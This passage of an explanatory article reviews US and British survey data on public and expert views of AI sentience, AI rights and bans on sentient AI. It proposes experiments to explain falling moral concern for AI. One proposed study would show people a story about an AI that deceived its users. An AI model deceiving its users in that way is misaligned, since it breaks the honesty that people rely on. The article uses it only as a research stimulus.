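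Politics is the least tested explanation. Anthis mentions data centres, job losses and "slop" (low-quality AI output), and expects a growing divide between people who care about AI and people who flatly oppose it. People could then come to oppose AI rights as part of opposing the companies that make AI. If this is already happening, answers should be spreading towards both ends of the scale, and the fall in concern should be concentrated in particular political groups.

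### Telling the explanations apart

The researchers recruit a new sample for each wave, so the results can't show individuals changing their minds. An 11-point fall could mean that 11 percent of people stopped agreeing and nobody else changed, or that 30 percent stopped and 19 percent started. Young adults replacing older ones can't explain the fall, because fewer than one adult in ten is replaced in five years and younger people tend to favour AI rights more.

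Following the same people for several years would help most. If threat is the cause, people who become more worried about AI should later show less moral concern for it, even if their view of how much it feels hasn't changed. Researchers could also randomly assign people to read about an AI that deceived its users, criminals who used AI for fraud, or a company that replaced its staff with AI, and then ask them the rights question. If only the story about the deceptive AI lowered support, people would be reacting to harmful AIs. If the story about replaced staff also lowered it, competition with humans would be part of the explanation.

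The survey already includes questions that allow an easier check, on whether animals and the environment belong in the moral circle. If agreement that they belong fell by a similar amount, Americans may have become less generous in general, or less inclined to agree with survey statements. Asking respondents what machine they had in mind would test the familiarity explanation almost as easily.

### What the public and AI researchers expect

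In May 2024, between the second and third AIMS waves, Dreksler and colleagues asked ordinary people and experts how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. They found no great difference between the two groups. If there had been a large one, we might expect ordinary people's views to change as they learned more.

| Median estimate | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
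|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |

The public and researchers disagreed mainly about whether such a system will ever exist. The median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that it never will, compared with 10 percent for the median researcher. Only about 6 percent of invited researchers took part, so those interested in AI may be overrepresented, although the invitation did not reveal the exact topic.

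Respondents also said how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it some moral consideration. The median threshold was 67 percent for the public and 65 percent for researchers. A person with the public's median views would therefore have granted no moral consideration to the AI of 2024, and would still be slightly below the threshold in 2100. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are about whether any such system will exist, while the threshold applies to a particular system.

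Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. As AI systems improved, the public could have concluded either that machines have experiences or that these jobs don't require them. The steady 17 percent in the AIMS survey suggests that few people came to believe that machines have experiences.

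Believing that an AI has experiences may also make people more afraid of it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. So evidence that a machine can feel might give people reason both to protect it and to fear it. Step 2 leaves out this fear, which could keep concern for AI systems from rising much even if more people came to believe they were sentient.

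The two surveys found very different levels of support for a ban, but much of the gap comes from their methods rather than from a change in opinion over the few months between them. In late 2024, 66 percent of AIMS respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AIs. Only 31 percent of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. The AIMS figure leaves out people with no opinion, and its scale has no neutral midpoint. Among people who took a side in the other survey, support was 43 percent (31 out of 72). Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their public sample through Prolific, where support in the AIMS survey was 57 percent. The comparable figures are therefore about 57 and 43 percent, and the difference in wording could explain some of the remaining gap.

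The public was still more cautious than the researchers. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17 percent of researchers.

### Attitudes outside the United States

Opinion of AI has also become more negative in Britain. In a regular survey by the Office for National Statistics, the share of adults in Great Britain who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14 percent in November 2023 to roughly a quarter in June 2026. The share who agreed barely changed (38 and 36 percent), so most of the increase was matched by a fall in neutral answers. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States more negative about AI than those in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

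Both polls cover AI's effects on people rather than people's obligations to AI, but they suggest a way to test the threat explanation. If worry about AI lowers moral concern for it, support for AI rights should have fallen in Britain too, and should have fallen less in countries such as Denmark and Spain, where people are less negative about AI.
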